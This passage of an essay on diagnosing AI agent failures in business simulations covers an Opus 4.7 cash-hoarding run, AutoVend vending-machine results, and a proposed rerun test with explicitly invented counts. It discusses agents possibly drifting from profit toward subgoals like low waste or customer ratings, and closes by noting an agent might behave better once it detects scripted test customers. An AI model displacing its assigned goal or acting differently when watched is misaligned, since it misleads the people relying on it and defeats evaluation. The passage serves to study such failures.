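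Claude Opus 4.7 is a better candidate for displacement. In its best run, it repeatedly decided to cut spending, wait and protect its cash. That is a sensible way for a company in trouble to aim for a high final balance, but Opus 4.7 finished with $70,620, about 93% less than it started with. Its memory file could have carried the policy from week to week after the reasons for it had gone. However, it may have believed that every investment would lose more than waiting did. In that case, telling it what a successful investment would earn might have changed its mind. Chen and colleagues have released the records of every agent's actions, which could help show whether Opus 4.7 still had reasons for the policy late in the run.

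### Losses in 20 vending machines

The direction of the errors is easier to measure in AutoVend, Shi and colleagues' simulation of 20 vending machines. Each agent started with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. Stock stayed in a shared warehouse until the agent paid 35 yuan to send a worker to a machine. The agent's score was its cash plus its unexpired stock, valued at cost. Shi and colleagues ran each model three times and compared the results with those of a program that used standard inventory formulas.

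In this table, the last column applies the formula from *The Hot Mess of AI*, with the program's result as the target:

| Agent | Mean final assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | Beat the target |
| Rule-based program | 211 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | 1% |
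| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | 11% |

Kimi K3, for example, missed the target by 119,000 yuan on average with a standard deviation of 42,000, so variance made up about 11% of its mean squared error (42² / (119² + 42²) ≈ 0.11). A higher target would make that share even smaller. Three runs per model is a small sample, but all 12 runs by the four weaker models fell short of the program, so their errors were mostly steady.

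The decisions that Shi and colleagues traced don't suggest that a rival goal caused this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to add four units to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more of a product than the warehouse held, corrected itself, and made the same four mistaken requests five days later. Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in about five weeks. The bundle included the unsold product it had already overstocked, at a cost of about 65 yuan a day in rent. This repetition resembles the copying that Arike and colleagues found in their fund managers.

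Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the figures most suggestive of goal drift. It wasted the least stock of any agent and its prices were the closest to optimal for the goods on its shelves, yet it made less than half as much as the program. Its machines were completely empty on a quarter of all machine-days, often while the warehouse held suitable products. These figures could come from an agent that had started to value low waste above profit, since empty shelves waste nothing, or from one that just restocked too rarely. No published log shows Sonnet 5.5 choosing low waste over sales.

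The results over time are also ambiguous. Growth slowed between the early and late parts of the simulation in 13 of the 15 runs, even though several agents got better at pricing or avoiding waste. The slowdown could be a sign of displaced goals, but DeepSeek's accounts show that it earned more from sales and spent most of the gain on storage and visits, which is a more ordinary cause.

### Rerunning the moment of failure

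None of these experiments can determine whether a particular shop's agent has a displaced goal or is incoherent, but their methods could be combined into a test that would. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes part of this test: putting the relevant information back into the context window just before the bad decision and checking whether the model still makes it. A fuller test would save the shop's whole state at that point, including the agent's context window, notes, stock and unanswered messages, and rerun the shop from there many times with different changes.

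Take the invented shop again, where the agent is about to raise its discount to 30% and sell for $1.40 what it buys for $1.50. Researchers could start 100 copies from that moment under each of five conditions and let them trade for a simulated week with scripted customers:

- **No change:** the copies continue from the saved state.
- **Reminder:** the permanent instructions repeat that the goal is profit.
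- **Conflict stated:** a message explains that every discounted sale loses 10 cents and that nobody will repay it.
- **Subgoal worthless:** a message announces that the shop will close for good on Sunday and that the supplier will buy back unsold stock at full price. Loyal customers then have no future value, and there is no reason to clear the shelves.
- **No requests:** the researchers remove all customers' requests for discounts.

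The table gives invented counts of how many copies would still be selling at a loss at the end of the week:

| Explanation | No change | Reminder | Conflict stated | Subgoal worthless | No requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal displacement | 95 | 90 | 85 | 90 | 90 |
| Incoherence | 30 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| False belief | 95 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 95 |
| Trained helpfulness | 90 | 70 | 60 | 85 | 10 |
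| Literal pursuit | 95 | 95 | 90 | 5 | 95 |

An agent with a displaced goal keeps pursuing a high rating whatever it learns about profit. If the agent is incoherent, only some copies of it repeat the discount, while others do unrelated things, such as doubling the price or asking about a van. If the agent falsely believes that the supplier repays the discount, only the message about repayment corrects it. An agent that gives the discount to be helpful may hesitate after a reminder, but it stops mainly when people stop asking. An agent that pursues profit literally sells at a loss to drive the machine next door out of business, and it stops when there will be no later profits to collect.

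A genuine investment in customer loyalty would produce the same counts as literal pursuit, so researchers would also have to check what the agent expected to gain. Mixed causes would give intermediate results. For example, if 50 copies kept the discount without any requests, trained helpfulness might have started the habit and the agent's notes might be sustaining it. Researchers could test whether the notes sustain it by deleting them in another set of copies.

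The number of copies also affects how precise the estimate is. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 copies but 22 points with five, the number that Backlund and Petersson ran for most models. A hundred copies can easily distinguish a rate of 95% from one of 5%, but not 90% from 85%. A real shop's customers can't repeat the same week a hundred times, so scripted customers would have to replace them. An agent that noticed the difference might behave better than it had in the shop.
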